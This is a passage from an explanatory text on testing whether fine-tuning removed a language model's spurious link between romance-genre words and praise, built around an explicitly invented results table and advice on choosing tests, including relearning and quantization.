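The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) says that reports of recovered knowledge should state what access the testers had, how many attempts they made and what reference they used. It also treats relearning and quantization, which stores weights at lower precision, as separate tests that each start from the same model. If they were run one after the other, the first change could affect the second result.

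### Reading a set of results

Suppose a builder fine-tunes a language model to stop it from treating "romantic" as a sign of praise. The table gives invented results.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate on 300 held-out pairs from the same generator | 18% | 0% |
| Flip rate on 300 pairs written by people | 17% | 4% |
| Extra errors on real negative reviews when the film is a romance | 20 points | 7 points |
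| Recommends the romance over an equally praised crime film, in 400 choices | 71% | 66% |
| Correct negative verdicts withdrawn after two challenges | Romances 31%, others 12% | Romances 14%, others 12% |
| Accuracy of a probe for genre | 97% | 96% |
| Verdicts changed by deleting genre from the activations | 16% (random control 2%) | 3% (random control 2%) |
| Flip rate on human pairs after brief training on book reviews | – | 14% (comparison model 5%) |

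Training clearly reduced the model's reliance on genre, but the first row overstates the improvement. The original model flipped about equally often on both sets of pairs, so the human pairs are not much harder. With 12 flips in 300, the true rate for human pairs is probably between 2% and 7%, above the 1% bound for the generated pairs. Part of the improvement seems to depend on the generator's style.

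The results on real reviews also improved, though seven points of extra errors remain. Swapping the genre words in the misclassified reviews would help show whether genre caused these errors or the reviews were just milder.

The preference for romances in recommendations fell by only five points across 400 choices, which could be chance. The training evidently changed how the model labels reviews much more than how it recommends films. If the product makes recommendations, the builder needs training pairs for that task too.

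The results for sustained questioning are better. Before training, challenges led to withdrawals much more often when the film was a romance. After training, the difference was only two points, so most of the remaining withdrawals come from a general tendency to give in when challenged.

The probe's accuracy is not a concern, since the word "romantic" is still in the input and the model may need to report the genre. Deleting genre from the activations now has almost the same effect as a random deletion, which is some evidence that the model seldom uses genre for its verdicts. But the 4% flip rate on human pairs shows that it still sometimes does, perhaps in a form that the deletion missed.

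The last row suggests that the association was partly hidden. The comparison model learned from balanced data from the start and received the same training on book reviews, but its flip rate reached only 5%. The builder should repeat the test over several training runs, because a single result could be due to chance. If the gap persists, the model may be good enough to label film reviews where a flip rate of a few per cent is tolerable, but not to release to people who will retrain it.

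### Choosing tests for the intended use

A company that deploys a fixed classifier for one kind of text should test it on held-out pairs, pairs from a second source and real counterexamples. If nobody will train the classifier further, relearning tests are optional because relearning has little bearing on how it will behave. Internal measurements are also optional, though they can help explain a failure. The company should test the exact version it will run, including any quantization, and repeat the tests if the incoming text changes.

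Tests of a chat model should also include indirect tasks and sustained questioning, because its users will ask for things the training pairs did not cover. If the aim is to keep users from getting a fact the model has stored, the tests should also include rephrased questions and prompts with examples.

Relearning matters most when other people will fine-tune the model, as they can with any model whose weights are public. The extra training should include the kinds of data those people are likely to use, as well as text unrelated to the association. After each run, the developer should repeat the tests on pairs, real examples and indirect tasks, because the association may return in only one of them. A developer who releases the weights should also release test pairs, so that anyone who retrains the model can measure the flip rate again.
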